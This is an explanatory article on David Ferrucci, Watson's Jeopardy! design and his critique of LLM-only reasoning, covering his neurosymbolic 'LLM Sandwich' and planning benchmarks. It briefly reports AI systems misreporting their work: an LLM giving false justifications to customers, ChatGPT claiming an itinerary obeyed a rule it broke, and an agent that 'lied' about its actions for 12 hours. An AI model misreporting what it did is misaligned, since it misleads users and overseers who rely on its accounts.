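# David Ferrucci's critique of the reliability of large language models

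## Ferrucci, Watson and the lessons he drew

David Ferrucci is an American computer scientist who led the IBM team behind Watson, the computer that beat two famous champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* on television in February 2011. He now argues that a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, should not make consequential decisions on its own, because its reasoning is not exact and nobody can trace it step by step. He wants a separate logical program to do the reasoning. Ferrucci encountered the problem early through Watson, which answered plain-English questions by weighing statistics. He also has a stake in the debate because he founded a company based on the approach he recommends.

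A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a vast set of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train it on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word-piece, and usually train it further to follow instructions. Nobody writes facts or rules of inference into it. Any it learns are spread across those numbers, and a person cannot simply read them off.

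Symbolic AI applies explicit, human-readable rules to explicit facts. A program given the fact that Henry David Thoreau was born in 1817, and the rule that people do not take jobs before they are born, will conclude that Thoreau took no job in 1594. It can also print the fact and the rule it used. But someone has to supply the facts and rules, and describing the world takes a great many of them. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Typically the network handles messy material such as ordinary language, and the symbolic part draws the conclusions. Ferrucci's company promotes a design of this kind called the "LLM Sandwich".

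Ferrucci trained in symbolic AI. His doctorate at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute was in knowledge representation and reasoning, the study of how to write knowledge down so that a machine can draw conclusions from it. In Life Stories' *David Ferrucci Interview*, recorded in April 2024, he recalled that even his master's thesis was a program that answered questions from a web of linked concepts. He then joined IBM Research, where he came to lead a team working on question answering. He left IBM in 2012 or 2013 (accounts differ) for the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, and founded Elemental Cognition in 2015. He worked at both for a time; O'Reilly's *David Ferrucci*, the opening of his chapter in the 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence*, lists him as founder of Elemental Cognition and director of applied AI at Bridgewater. In April 2024 he was still introducing himself as Elemental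 Cognition's chief executive. That December the Center for Global Enterprise (2024), a non-profit chaired by the former IBM chairman Samuel Palmisano, launched the Institute for Advanced Enterprise AI with Ferrucci as managing director.

### How Watson answered a clue

IBM executives began offering the *Jeopardy!* project around the research division in 2004, and for two years everyone turned it down. The show's clues are witty and indirect, a player must buzz in ahead of two rivals, and a wrong answer costs money. A contestant therefore has to judge quickly whether an answer is good enough to risk. Ferrucci told Life Stories that question-answering systems of the day got about 35% right on a much easier version of the task, while winning at *Jeopardy!* required at least 75%.

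In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) reported that IBM's earlier system scored about 33% on the field's standard test questions and 13% on a sample of 500 *Jeopardy!* clues. On the 5% of clues where that system was most confident, it was right less than half the time. Human champions were typically first to buzz in on 40% to 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right.

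Ferrucci (2013) explained that it was hopeless to translate each clue into logic and derive the answer, as someone with his training might have tried, because the clues are too irregular to map to axioms. The clues varied widely. *Building Watson* reports that a sample of 20,000 asked for 2,500 explicitly named kinds of thing, and that the 200 most common kinds covered less than half the sample. Watson could look up the answer directly in a curated database for fewer than 2% of clues. So the team built DeepQA, an architecture that ran many imperfect methods side by side and learned how far to trust each.

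Watson began by analyzing the clue. One of the paper's examples is "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." Several parsers worked out the clue's grammar, while other routines looked for the word that names the kind of answer wanted (here only "he") and for parts that the system could solve separately. Watson had no internet connection during play, so it then searched a stored library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, and pulled several hundred candidate answers from the results. The aim at this stage was to miss as little as possible, because Watson could not later choose a right answer that wasn't on the list. For about 85% of questions, the right answer was among the top 250 candidates. A quick filter then cut the list to roughly 100.

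Watson then searched again for passages that contained each surviving candidate alongside the terms of the clue, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the results. One passage read "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A scorer that counts shared words rates Ford and Nixon about equally, while one that compares logical structure favors Nixon, because the clue is about the person who received the pardon. Other scorers checked geography, dates or the reliability of the source. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's two leading candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes, and a check on dates ruled out Thoreau. Watson therefore used some symbolic reasoning, as one of dozens of scoring methods.

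Finally, Watson merged duplicate candidates, such as Abraham Lincoln and Honest Abe, and combined each candidate's scores into a single confidence, an estimate of the chance that the answer was right. The team ran the system on old questions with known answers and used machine learning to find the weighting of scores that best predicted which candidates were correct. If the top candidate's confidence exceeded a threshold, Watson buzzed. The decision also depended on the state of the game, since a player with little to lose can risk a less certain answer.

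That confidence number mattered as much as the answers did. Suppose two systems would each get 40 clues right out of 100 if they had to answer them all, but each may choose 50 to answer. If the first can identify its right answers perfectly, it will choose those 40 and ten others, for a score of 80%. If the second cannot identify them at all, it will get about 40% right. The two have the same knowledge, but only the first could win at *Jeopardy!*. By 2010 Watson could attempt 70% of clues and get about 85% of those right. It had needed two hours per question on a single processor. According to IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*, the final machine spread the work over 2,880 processor cores and took about three seconds.

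Watson had won 64% of its practice games against former contestants when the 2010 paper appeared, and Ferrucci put the chance of losing the televised match at 25% to 30%. Watson won easily, with $77,147 to Ken Jennings's $24,000 and Brad Rutter's $21,600. Some of that margin came from its speed on the buzzer. Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’*, reported that Watson could press in as little as 10 milliseconds when highly confident, and that IBM's researchers acknowledged the benefit.

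### "What is Toronto?????"

Watson's best-known mistake came in the Final Jeopardy round of the first game, where every contestant must answer even when unsure. The category was U.S. Cities, and the clue described a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. Both humans wrote Chicago, but Watson wrote Toronto, with five question marks that the team used to signal low confidence.

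Published figures for that confidence differ. Rashid (2011) gave about 30% in *IBM’s Watson Wins in ‘Jeopardy,’ Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography*, drawing on Ferrucci's analysis on IBM's blog. The journalist Stephen Baker, who followed the team for a book, put it at 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago, in an account quoted in Mind Matters' *Why did Watson think Toronto was in the U.S.A.?* (2019). Baker's figures are probably the better ones, since they are more specific and include the runner-up. He added that Watson would not have buzzed on an ordinary clue. By either account, Watson's confidence was low enough to keep its bet small. It bet only $947, less than 3% of its money, and finished the game with $35,734.

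Watson considered Toronto because it had learned from past games that category names are a weak guide to the answer. In *The best books on Watson*, an interview with Roell, Baker gives the example of a category on American novelists whose clue describes a book, so the right response is *The Catcher in the Rye*, not J. D. Salinger. A firm rule that answers under U.S. Cities must be U.S. cities would have ruled out Toronto, but similar rules would have caused errors in other cases. Ferrucci told Markoff that the team had "failed to deeply understand what was going on there."

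Watson's answer was wrong, but its low confidence score indicated that it might be, although the episode is often told as a joke about a stupid machine. In a quiz, that score is enough, because a player can bet small and move on. A doctor treating a patient has less use for an answer with 14% confidence unless she can also see the evidence behind it.

### What Ferrucci concluded, and what others did

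Ferrucci considers Watson a success at the task it was built for. In the 2024 interview he called it the most advanced open-domain question-answering system of its time, and complained that people "hyped" it as something more than it was. In the 2019 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *David Ferrucci*, he recalled deciding at the outset that the team would not try to make the machine understand language, because nobody could solve that problem in three to five years. He judged that Watson had succeeded at question answering and not at language understanding, which he said "was not the goal."

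He illustrated the gap with a story about his daughter's first-grade homework. She had read that water flowing over turbines produces electricity, and she had to answer how electricity is created. She could match "created" to "produced" and copy the right answer, but told him she had no idea what it meant. Much of Watson's success came from roughly this kind of matching, with far more text and better scoring.

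In "One Man's Dream of Fusing A.I. With Common Sense," published in *The New York Times* in August 2022, Steve Lohr wrote that Watson had no path of reasoning to explain its decisions. That is mostly fair, but Watson could show how it had scored its candidate answers. *Building Watson* describes "evidence profiles," which group each candidate's scores under headings such as location, popularity and source reliability. Asked which country shares Chile's longest land border, Watson ranked Argentina above Bolivia. The profile showed that Bolivia did well on popularity, because of news coverage of a border dispute, while Argentina did better on geography and supporting passages. Such a profile is informative, but it breaks down a weighted vote and doesn't give a chain of steps from facts to conclusion that someone could check one at a time.

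While still at IBM, Ferrucci described plans for a medical system that would explain how it arrived at its recommendations, show doctors the relevant documents and ask for the missing facts that would raise its confidence. IBM's later attempt to sell Watson for cancer care had serious problems, but Ferrucci had left the company by then, and he has not based his critique of large language models on that failure.

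At Bridgewater, where advice leads to large bets with other people's money, advisers had to explain their reasoning as well as be right often. An example from the 2019 podcast seems to fit such a firm. An employee tells you to buy, you ask why, and the employee cites a good feeling. The employee may have been right before, but you are about to risk the company on the advice.

Ferrucci concluded that AI systems should separate language, logic and knowledge, which he thinks LLMs mix together. He told Life Stories that language systems should handle communication, general-purpose problem solvers should do the exact inference, and every piece of knowledge should be traceable to its source. He says he left IBM to pursue this idea, years before LLMs became famous.

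### What he thought before ChatGPT

The earlier interviews largely support that claim, though his vocabulary has changed. In 2019 Ferrucci talked mostly about "frameworks," the shared background of goals, causes and values through which people interpret events. He said Elemental Cognition was already combining neural networks that find patterns with explicit structures for reasoning over them. He was optimistic about where this would lead. In the 2018 book he said that artificial general intelligence needed no enormous breakthrough, and on the podcast he guessed that it was closer to 20 years away than to 10.

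Ferrucci had also voiced his main worry about language models three years before ChatGPT came out. He told Fridman that a machine with enough data could become a "super parrot" that produces what a person might say in similar circumstances, but without an underlying interpretation that would survive close questioning. He acknowledged that people do this too. He thought humans were both statistical language machines and capable reasoners, and that it was hard to tell from the outside which ability they were using.

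One of his doubts has held up less well. He did not think a machine could learn to hold a fluent, structured, reasoned conversation purely from data, because he did not know where anyone would find enough examples. ChatGPT learned most of its fluency from data, though its makers also had people write and rate sample conversations, which is close to the "bootstrapping" Ferrucci suggested to get around the shortage.

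Ferrucci wanted explanations for grave decisions that one person makes about another, such as a prison sentence, a refusal of parole or a choice of medical treatment. He argued that a human being has to take responsibility for such a decision, and can do so only if that person understands and agrees with the reasoning. He did not require explanations from every machine. If driverless cars were ten times safer than human drivers, he said, he was not sure he would care that they could not explain their driving, although someone would still have to settle who was liable after a crash.

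Ferrucci returned to his father's case. After a cardiac arrest and a slow ambulance, doctors told him that his father was brain dead, reasoning that 98% of patients with the same four features are. He asked for direct evidence about his father's own brain. The doctors answered that this was how they made the decision, and he refused to sign the do-not-resuscitate order. About a day later, he said, his father was sitting up in bed with no brain damage.

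The story is powerful, but it is weak evidence because a rule that is right 98% of the time will be wrong for one patient in fifty, and the families of the other 49 have no such story to tell. Ferrucci partly conceded this when he told Fridman that someone would have to run studies and count how often a direct examination beats the statistics to know which method is better. His stronger point was that there was little to lose by looking harder, since his father would have died anyway if the doctors were right.

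Fridman also raised the objection that an explanation may have nothing to do with the truth and only needs to convince people. Ferrucci did not really deny this. He said that even a mathematical proof has to persuade other mathematicians before it counts, and that a group of people who reason badly will accept bad explanations.

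## Ferrucci's case against relying on a language model alone

In 2019 Ferrucci worried that a machine might produce plausible talk with no interpretation behind it. In 2024, when ChatGPT was widely used, he developed that worry into an argument about language itself in three posts on the website of his company, Elemental Cognition. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM colleague who summarized the series that July, credits all three posts to him.

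Ferrucci accepts most uses of LLMs and thinks they work very well for search, summaries, poems and emails. He objects to relying on an LLM to produce the answer without an outside solver when the problem needs a long chain of exact steps and a mistake is expensive. His examples include planning a supply chain and optimizing an investment portfolio.

### From ambiguous words to untraceable answers

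Ordinary language is efficient because speakers leave much of the meaning to shared experience, but this also means that two people can read the same words differently. In the second Elemental Cognition post, Ferrucci gives the example of the instruction "Take one dose bi-weekly." One patient will take a dose twice a week and another will take one every two weeks, a fourfold difference, and neither will notice a problem.

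Ferrucci argues that people invented mathematics, logic and programming languages to remove this ambiguity. In a formal language every expression has one exact meaning, and a fixed procedure determines what follows from it. A working program always gives the same output for the same input. When people must get a decision right, they may start in ordinary language, but they then encode the problem in a stricter one.

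An LLM answering alone skips that encoding and relies on how people have used words in similar contexts. Ferrucci accepts that it can mimic logical patterns in its training text, but he doesn't think this amounts to reliable reasoning. In his April 2024 interview with Life Stories, he contrasted it with how people think when they think well. They check where a claim comes from, weigh it, connect it to data and then reason mathematically from it, partly to guard against their own biases. An LLM runs these steps together, so nobody can inspect the fact or rule behind an answer.

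One consequence is that answers vary. *Beyond LLMs* (Chu-Carroll, Beck and colleagues, 2024), which Ferrucci co-wrote, says it is well known that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could respond differently to the same input even with its randomness setting at zero. The paper did not measure how often this happened.

Errors are also hard to diagnose. Ferrucci compares the user of an LLM to a programmer who insists that the program is correct and that the compiler, which translates it into machine code, just translated it incorrectly this time. No programmer would accept such a compiler, yet a user can reasonably think "my prompts are probably fine" when an LLM goes wrong.

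An LLM's errors are most dangerous when they are convincing. A client told Ferrucci about an LLM that answered customers' questions fluently, but some of its answers were wrong, and it gave false justifications for them. The customers did not know the subject, so they believed the wrong answers along with the right ones. Elemental Cognition argued in an unsigned post that a software engineer can fix an LLM's draft code and anyone can fix a draft email, but people who consult an expert usually can't tell whether the advice is right.

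Ferrucci's argument is weakest where he infers unreliable reasoning from ambiguous language. Developers also train LLMs on programs and mathematics, which are written in formal languages, and a careful person can work out a staff rota in plain English without a mistake. An ambiguous prescription would be a problem for a logical engine too, since somebody has to decide what "bi-weekly" means before the engine can use it. Ferrucci's point about procedure is stronger. Nothing in an LLM's design forces each step of its reasoning to follow from the last, and a user who gets a wrong answer has no rule to correct.

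### "Do not, and will not"

In the second post, Ferrucci wrote that LLMs alone "do not, and will not" meet businesses' expectations for solving complex problems, because of how they work. He and his colleagues had tested one model of the time, GPT-4, against their own system, but his claim about future models was a prediction. He argued that neither fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) nor prompting a model to write out its steps could match what a reasoning engine offers.

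He supported the prediction with some arithmetic. If an LLM gets each step right 90% of the time and a single error spoils the result, its chance of a correct answer is 35% after 10 steps and 12% after 20. The 90% is illustrative, however, and at 99.9% per step the chance after 20 steps is 98%. The calculation also assumes that the model never catches a mistake, whereas people get through long calculations largely by checking them. Whether future LLMs would fall short therefore depended on how accurate each step became and how well the models learned to check their work.

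Ferrucci also argued that no finite set of data can guarantee 100% reliability. There may always be some input on which the model fails, and it would be very hard to know when or why. This is true, and will be true of better models, but it only rules out a guarantee. Human experts can't offer one either, and the standard in the unsigned company post is only that computers be "at least as reliably correct as human experts." In his own posts, Ferrucci asks for answers that are right every time. If "reliably" means with a guarantee, "will not" is close to true by definition. If it means "with very few errors," only tests of newer models can show whether "will not" is correct.

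Another of his arguments would hold even if LLMs became very accurate. He sees no advantage in training an LLM to imitate exact methods for these problems, because those methods already exist and need little computing power. He jokes that doing so is like "brushing your teeth through your ears." Elemental Cognition said that its own engine could run on a phone.

By December 2024 he was putting the point more cautiously. Meyer (2024) quoted him in the *Fortune* article *Generative AI can’t shake its reliability problem* as saying that LLMs are "not designed to perform formal computation," which he considers a job for ordinary programs. An LLM might still manage a task that nobody designed it for. In the same article, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, insists, to the contrary, that deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) will "be able to do everything."

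### The LLM Sandwich

Ferrucci's remedy, the LLM Sandwich, places a reasoning engine between LLMs. The LLMs help people put knowledge in and get answers out. The reasoning engine is a program that derives those answers from formal rules by a fixed procedure. As Ferrucci put it in the third Elemental Cognition post, "the reasoning engine solves the problem, not the LLM."

An expert starts with the rules of a field, such as which nurses may work which shifts. An LLM assistant helps translate them from ordinary English into Cogent, a restricted English that the company designed so that each sentence has one exact meaning. The expert can read and check each sentence separately, without knowing how to program. A compiler then looks for errors, reports any inferences it needs to fill gaps, and turns the text into logic.

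The engine combines those rules with the facts of the case. According to Chu-Carroll and colleagues, it uses answer set programming, in which the programmer describes what a valid answer must look like and a solver searches for one. The engine returns the best valid answer, or identifies the rules that prevent one. During a conversation, an LLM turns the user's request into instructions for the engine and helps present the result in readable English.

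The paper's sample program schedules nurses, and a much smaller rota shows the idea. Nurses A, B and C must each take a different shift: morning, evening or night. A cannot work nights, and B must work before C. Of the six possible rotas, only A-B-C and B-A-C, written in shift order, obey both rules. If A would rather work mornings, the engine can penalize any other shift for A, and it will choose A-B-C.

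Now add a rule that C cannot work nights either:

| Morning, evening, night | A not on nights | B before C | C not on nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | obeyed | obeyed | **broken** |
| A, C, B | obeyed | **broken** | obeyed |
| B, A, C | obeyed | obeyed | **broken** |
| B, C, A | **broken** | obeyed | obeyed |
| C, A, B | obeyed | **broken** | obeyed |
| C, B, A | **broken** | **broken** | obeyed |

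Every rota breaks at least one rule. An engine can show this without listing every rota. Neither A nor C can work nights, so B must. But the night shift comes last, so B cannot work before C. Such shortcuts are essential in practice, because 20 nurses and 20 shifts would allow more than two quintillion rotas.

The engine can then identify the three rules that clash. Dropping any one of them makes a rota possible again. For example, if A agrees to work nights, B-C-A is valid. This is what Ferrucci means by a traceable decision. The manager learns that no rota exists and why, and can choose which rule to relax. The engine guarantees only that its answer follows from the rules it receives, so it will apply a wrong rule exactly as written.

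Elemental Cognition's main public example is a planner for oneworld, an airline alliance whose members include British Airways and American Airlines. The alliance sells a round-the-world ticket that covers up to 16 destinations within a year, but each itinerary must satisfy dozens of rules. As of 2020, most customers still booked these trips through human travel agents. According to the unsigned company post, there are about 10^34 possible combinations of cities, far too many for a chatbot that follows a prewritten flowchart.

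The company also gave ChatGPT a list of cities and a simplified rule about entering each continent only once. ChatGPT wrote a readable itinerary and said the route obeyed the rule, but the route left Europe and South America and later returned to both. The oneworld planner uses a language model only to interpret what the traveler types. The planner restates its interpretation in words and graphics so that the traveler can correct a misreading. When a request breaks a rule, the planner explains the problem and how to fix it.

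Chu-Carroll and colleagues concede that their approach costs more to develop than writing a prompt for an LLM, and somebody has to keep the rules up to date. Jaime Sevilla, director of the research institute Epoch AI, told Meyer that anyone proposing a neurosymbolic method needs to explain convincingly how it will keep improving with more computing power, as LLMs have. Sevilla also noted that an LLM, like a person, can use a calculator. Some people count an LLM with such a tool as neurosymbolic. If they are right, Ferrucci's remedy is less distinctive than it sounds, though his criticism of an LLM working alone still applies.

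### What he grants

Ferrucci's own design depends on LLMs, and he praises them. In the first post he called them "brilliant" at translating natural language into formal languages. He told Life Stories in April 2024 that recent progress was revolutionary. He expected systems that combine LLMs with other techniques to keep AI advancing without another "winter," a period when interest and funding collapse.

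Ferrucci has since gone further on *Architecting the AI Enterprise*, a podcast from Unqork, where he is now chief AI officer and chief technology officer. Unqork sells large organizations a way to build software from a controlled set of components. In the opening episode, which Unqork published after he had left Elemental Cognition, he said that the really hard problems tend to be probabilistic by nature. He gave markets and medicine as examples, noting that a drug may work only 75% of the time.

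This seems to conflict with his 2024 posts, which listed major investment decisions among the problems that need 100% accuracy, but the two positions are compatible if the forecast is separate from the calculation. Nobody can be sure of next year's returns, but given a forecast and a list of limits, an exact method can find the best portfolio. Ferrucci objects that people also use LLMs for the calculation, which introduces avoidable errors.

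On the podcast, he also offered a simpler remedy than the Sandwich. He said that for half the problems people give to LLMs, they should instead ask the LLM to help write deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input. This still keeps the LLM from deciding each case, but does not require Cogent or a special engine.

In a 2026 episode from Unqork, Ferrucci discussed agents, LLM-based systems that carry out tasks with some independence. He said the big bottleneck in conventional software is that people have to specify every unusual case in advance. Agents spare them from this, he said, and his team now does things it would not have attempted before. But engineers have to measure how often an agent succeeds, and repeat the tests whenever the underlying model changes.

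He also restated his earlier point about ambiguity. Most descriptions of a problem leave gaps, and an LLM fills them with assumptions so that it always has an answer. He thinks users have to recognize that those gaps are their responsibility. He complained that one model wasted about 12 hours of his time because, as he put it, it "lied" about what it was doing. He had it write a three-page confession. "We can't rely on them one hundred percent," he said, so a human has to be accountable for knowing what they are doing.

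### His commercial interest

Ferrucci was selling the alternative he recommended. His 2024 posts appeared on the website of his company, Elemental Cognition, and the third is largely a sales pitch, in which he said he believed there was "no better alternative" to the company's approach. A company press release then advertised "100% accuracy" in the comparison with GPT-4 and quoted him as saying that the research sent a clear message to the industry.

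The conflict of interest has continued in his later jobs. He worked with several of his co-authors from Elemental Cognition at the Institute for Advanced Enterprise AI (IAEAi), which offered organizations language models combined with "a unique reasoning engine." Unqork sells the kind of controls he now says companies need as AI speeds up their programming.

In his defense, Ferrucci held the basic view before there was an LLM industry to compete with. People with no stake in the company had similar doubts. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, the academic computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati described LLMs as giant memories that are not necessarily truthful, and saw nothing in their training or use to suggest that they could reason in a principled way.

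Chu-Carroll and colleagues quote a late-2023 interview in which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that reasoning was the main thing LLMs were bad at, even though he had good reason to play the problem down. His remark supports Ferrucci's description of the models of that time, but not the prediction that LLMs would remain bad at reasoning. Within a year, OpenAI had released o1, a model that works through a series of steps before it answers.

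Ferrucci's commercial interest matters most for claims that outsiders cannot easily check. Anyone can verify the nurse rota or multiply 0.9 by itself, but the 100% figure comes from a test that the company designed and ran, on the type of problem its engine is meant to solve.

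## Whether language models can get problems with many rules right

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, thinks most AI researchers of the last century were wrong to start with logical reasoning. He told Mounk in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence* that they did so because it seemed distinctively human. He would start with perception and intuition, which other animals also have, and said that once a machine has those, "reasoning comes next."

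Hinton also argues that reasoning can improve a network without new data. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, uses a neural network to suggest promising moves. It then works through what might follow, and if a move keeps leading to defeat, it adjusts the network to rate that move lower. Hinton thinks language models can test their beliefs in a similar way. If a model's reasoning leads to a conclusion it already rejects, there is a mistake somewhere, and the model can learn from it. He therefore expects such models to get "hugely smarter without a lot more data" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). Fortune (2025) quoted him in December as saying that AI was progressing even faster than he had thought, particularly at reasoning.

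A contradiction between beliefs does not show which one is wrong, and consistent beliefs can all be false. Chess avoids this problem because its rules settle who won. Staff rotas and flight itineraries are similar, since a simple program can check a proposed answer against the rules. Hinton's argument is therefore strongest on the kind of problem Ferrucci uses as an example.

Jaime Sevilla makes the more modest point that an LLM can use a calculator, as people do. Neither he nor Hinton seems to have answered Ferrucci directly, but developers have since pursued both ideas.

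Developers typically make a reasoning model by having an LLM attempt many problems whose answers a program can check, then adjusting it to favor the kinds of steps that led to right answers. Given the first version of the nurse rota, such a model might write A-C-B, detect that B must come before C, and try B-A-C instead. This resembles the search procedure that Ferrucci found missing, but the model isn't guaranteed to detect every broken rule.

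A model with a code tool can instead write a short program that lists all six rotas and tests each one, so the computer does the exact work. The model may still misstate a rule in the program, but the LLM Sandwich reduces this risk by having an expert read each rule. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, argued in a 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, that recent models prove his side right. He has a point insofar as they get their answers by running code, but then a business can get much of what Ferrucci recommends from an ordinary chatbot.

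### The 2024 comparison with GPT-4

Elemental Cognition's own evidence, from February 2024, predates these models. Chu-Carroll and colleagues gave GPT-4 the business rules for three tasks in its instructions and asked it for the best plan for each. In the staffing task, GPT-4 had to assign employees to projects so that the work finished as early as possible. The team generated 87 cases by drawing at random from 20 projects and 10 employees. In the travel task, GPT-4 had to find the shortest permitted route between cities. The team took 137 itineraries from the logs of its oneworld planner and shuffled the cities. In the degree planning task, GPT-4 had to plan the missing semesters of a degree. The team made 40 cases by deleting the last one to five semesters from valid transcripts in eight business majors.

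The team then tested whether GPT-4 could recognize and repair invalid plans that it had produced itself.

| Task | Cases | Valid plans | Best possible plans | Invalid plans to repair | Recognized as invalid | Repaired, of those recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing | 87 | 46% | 0% | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| Travel | 137 | 77% | 51% | 20 | 75% | 47% |
| Degree planning | 40 | 10% | 10% | 36 | 42% | 7% |

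Elemental Cognition scored a best plan as 1 and a valid but inferior plan as 0.5. It reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 32% to 12% as the problems got harder, while its own systems scored 100% throughout. The 32% is the average of GPT-4's scores on the three tasks over all cases, including the hard ones. If every case counted equally, GPT-4 would have scored about 42%, because travel was its best task and supplied more than half the cases. The 12% covers the hardest fifth of cases, where GPT-4 produced no valid plans for staffing or degrees. The paper's figures give 13%, so the company probably rounded down.

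The travel problem was easier because a traveler who finishes each continent before moving on will usually satisfy the rules. When the team replaced the fare rules with an instruction to do that, GPT-4's share of valid plans rose from 77% to 84%.

The company also reported that, averaged over the three tasks, GPT-4 recognized 40% of invalid plans and repaired 18%. The repair rate counts only plans that GPT-4 had recognized as invalid. Working back from the percentages gives about 31 of the 103 invalid plans recognized and about 8 repaired, so GPT-4 repaired only about 8% of all the invalid plans.

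Some of the numbers are inconsistent. If 77% of the travel plans were valid, about 31 were invalid, but the repair test used only 20. The second run, with 84% valid, would still leave about 22, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In staffing, GPT-4 produced about 40 valid plans overall but got only 11% of the "80% most complex" cases right. If that means 80% of the 87 cases, the 17 or so easiest would have to contain 32 valid plans. Perhaps the team divided the range of difficulty into fifths and many cases were at the easy end, but GPT-4 clearly did badly either way.

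The design favored Elemental Cognition in several ways. The company ran the test itself, on only one rival model, and apparently gave that model no solver or code tool. That is a fair test of an LLM alone, but OpenAI already offered a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. The travel cases came from the company's own logs, so requests that its planner couldn't handle may be missing. The repair test contained only invalid plans, so a program that rejected every plan would have scored 100% at recognizing them.

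Chu-Carroll and colleagues also do not explain how they established which plan was best. If their own engine supplied the reference answer, its perfect score partly measures agreement with itself. An exact solver can prove that no better plan exists under the rules it has, so this problem is less serious than it seems. But any correct solver with the right rules would score 100%, and the test did not measure how often a company gets the rules right, which is the harder question.

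### Long plans and accumulating errors

Ferrucci's arithmetic is one version of a general argument that errors accumulate over many steps. If a system gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake 67% of the time, and 100 steps 13% of the time. But if it finds and fixes nine in ten of its errors, the error rate falls to 0.2% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises to 82%.

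In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, later updated with newer models), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested LLMs on 360 new planning tasks they had written. The tasks were of eight kinds, including stacking blocks, delivering goods and pushing boxes around a warehouse. Each task listed the possible actions, the starting position and the goal in a formal language, so the models did not have to interpret ambiguous English. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. In a second version of the tasks, the researchers replaced all the meaningful names with random strings to see whether the models relied on familiar words.

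| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than planners that won the field's most recent international competition. This is strong evidence against the claim that LLMs alone cannot solve such problems because of how they work. Some of its success may come from familiarity, since Gemini often recognized four of the eight puzzles even under random names. But it did nearly as well as before on the four it did not recognize.

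GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps for a puzzle in which an elevator carries passengers between floors. At 98% accuracy per step, the chance of producing a valid plan that long would be less than one in a quadrillion. Even a 50% chance would require about 99.96% accuracy per step. A single success in a repetitive puzzle is weak evidence of the model's usual accuracy, but it shows that models can sustain far longer chains of steps than the 98% calculation suggests.

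The results varied by task, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks of one kind but only 16 of 45 in a puzzle about planetary rovers, where one conventional planner solved 34. The conventional planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, while the LLMs needed vastly more computing power. So Ferrucci's point about computing requirements still holds, at least for problems that someone has already put into a formal language. *SokoBench* (2026), another planning test, cites 2025 research that found LLMs still planned poorly without external tools.

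Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, but businesses often want the best one. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest plan for building a tower out of blocks buried in other towers. If each target block starts in a different tower, the shortest plan follows a simple recipe, which is to clear the blocks on top of the targets, at two steps per block, and then stack the targets, at two steps for each one after the first. If three targets have two, zero and three blocks on top of them, the shortest plan takes 14 steps.

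Gemini found the shortest plan for some puzzles with more than 100 target blocks. A conventional planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the puzzles, but it had only 60 seconds for each. Gemini solved about 58% of the puzzles in this set, and only 21% with the shortest plan, so Bohnet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, are too generous in describing its results as "near-perfect." When the researchers put two target blocks in each tower, so the simple recipe no longer worked, Gemini still solved about 58%, but only 10% with the shortest plan. Its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Gemini seems to be good at following a known recipe for a very long time, but less good at finding the best plan without one.

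### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that reasoning models solved small puzzles but failed completely on larger ones. The best-known example was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

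Critics objected that the models had to write out every move, and that the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limit. Some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles also had no solution. A model that fails to list thousands of moves can easily write a short program that prints them. These are good objections to the results on the largest puzzles, but the models also failed on smaller ones whose answers would have fit within the limit.

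In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus dismisses the replies to Apple as "weak sauce." He points out that the most popular rebuttal was a joke, written with AI and full of errors, but the objections about length and unsolvable puzzles do not depend on that rebuttal. Marcus also cites a 2026 experiment at Tufts University in which a hybrid system solved a three-block version of the puzzle 95% of the time, against 34% for the best neural model. With four blocks, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models never did. However, those neural models were designed to control robots and were not reasoning models that work in text, and as Marcus acknowledges, the researchers built the hybrid for this task.

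Marcus's more durable conclusion is that LLMs are "no substitute for good well-specified conventional algorithms." Ferrucci would agree, and the conclusion is hard to dispute for the Tower of Hanoi. The later planning results show that the point where models break down moves as they improve, but that they still fail intermittently before reaching it. A manager therefore cannot tell in advance which rota will be bad.

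### Average accuracy and guarantees

The newest models make few errors on difficult problems with one checkable answer. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's release post for its 2026 model, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It also reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games whose rules the player must work out.

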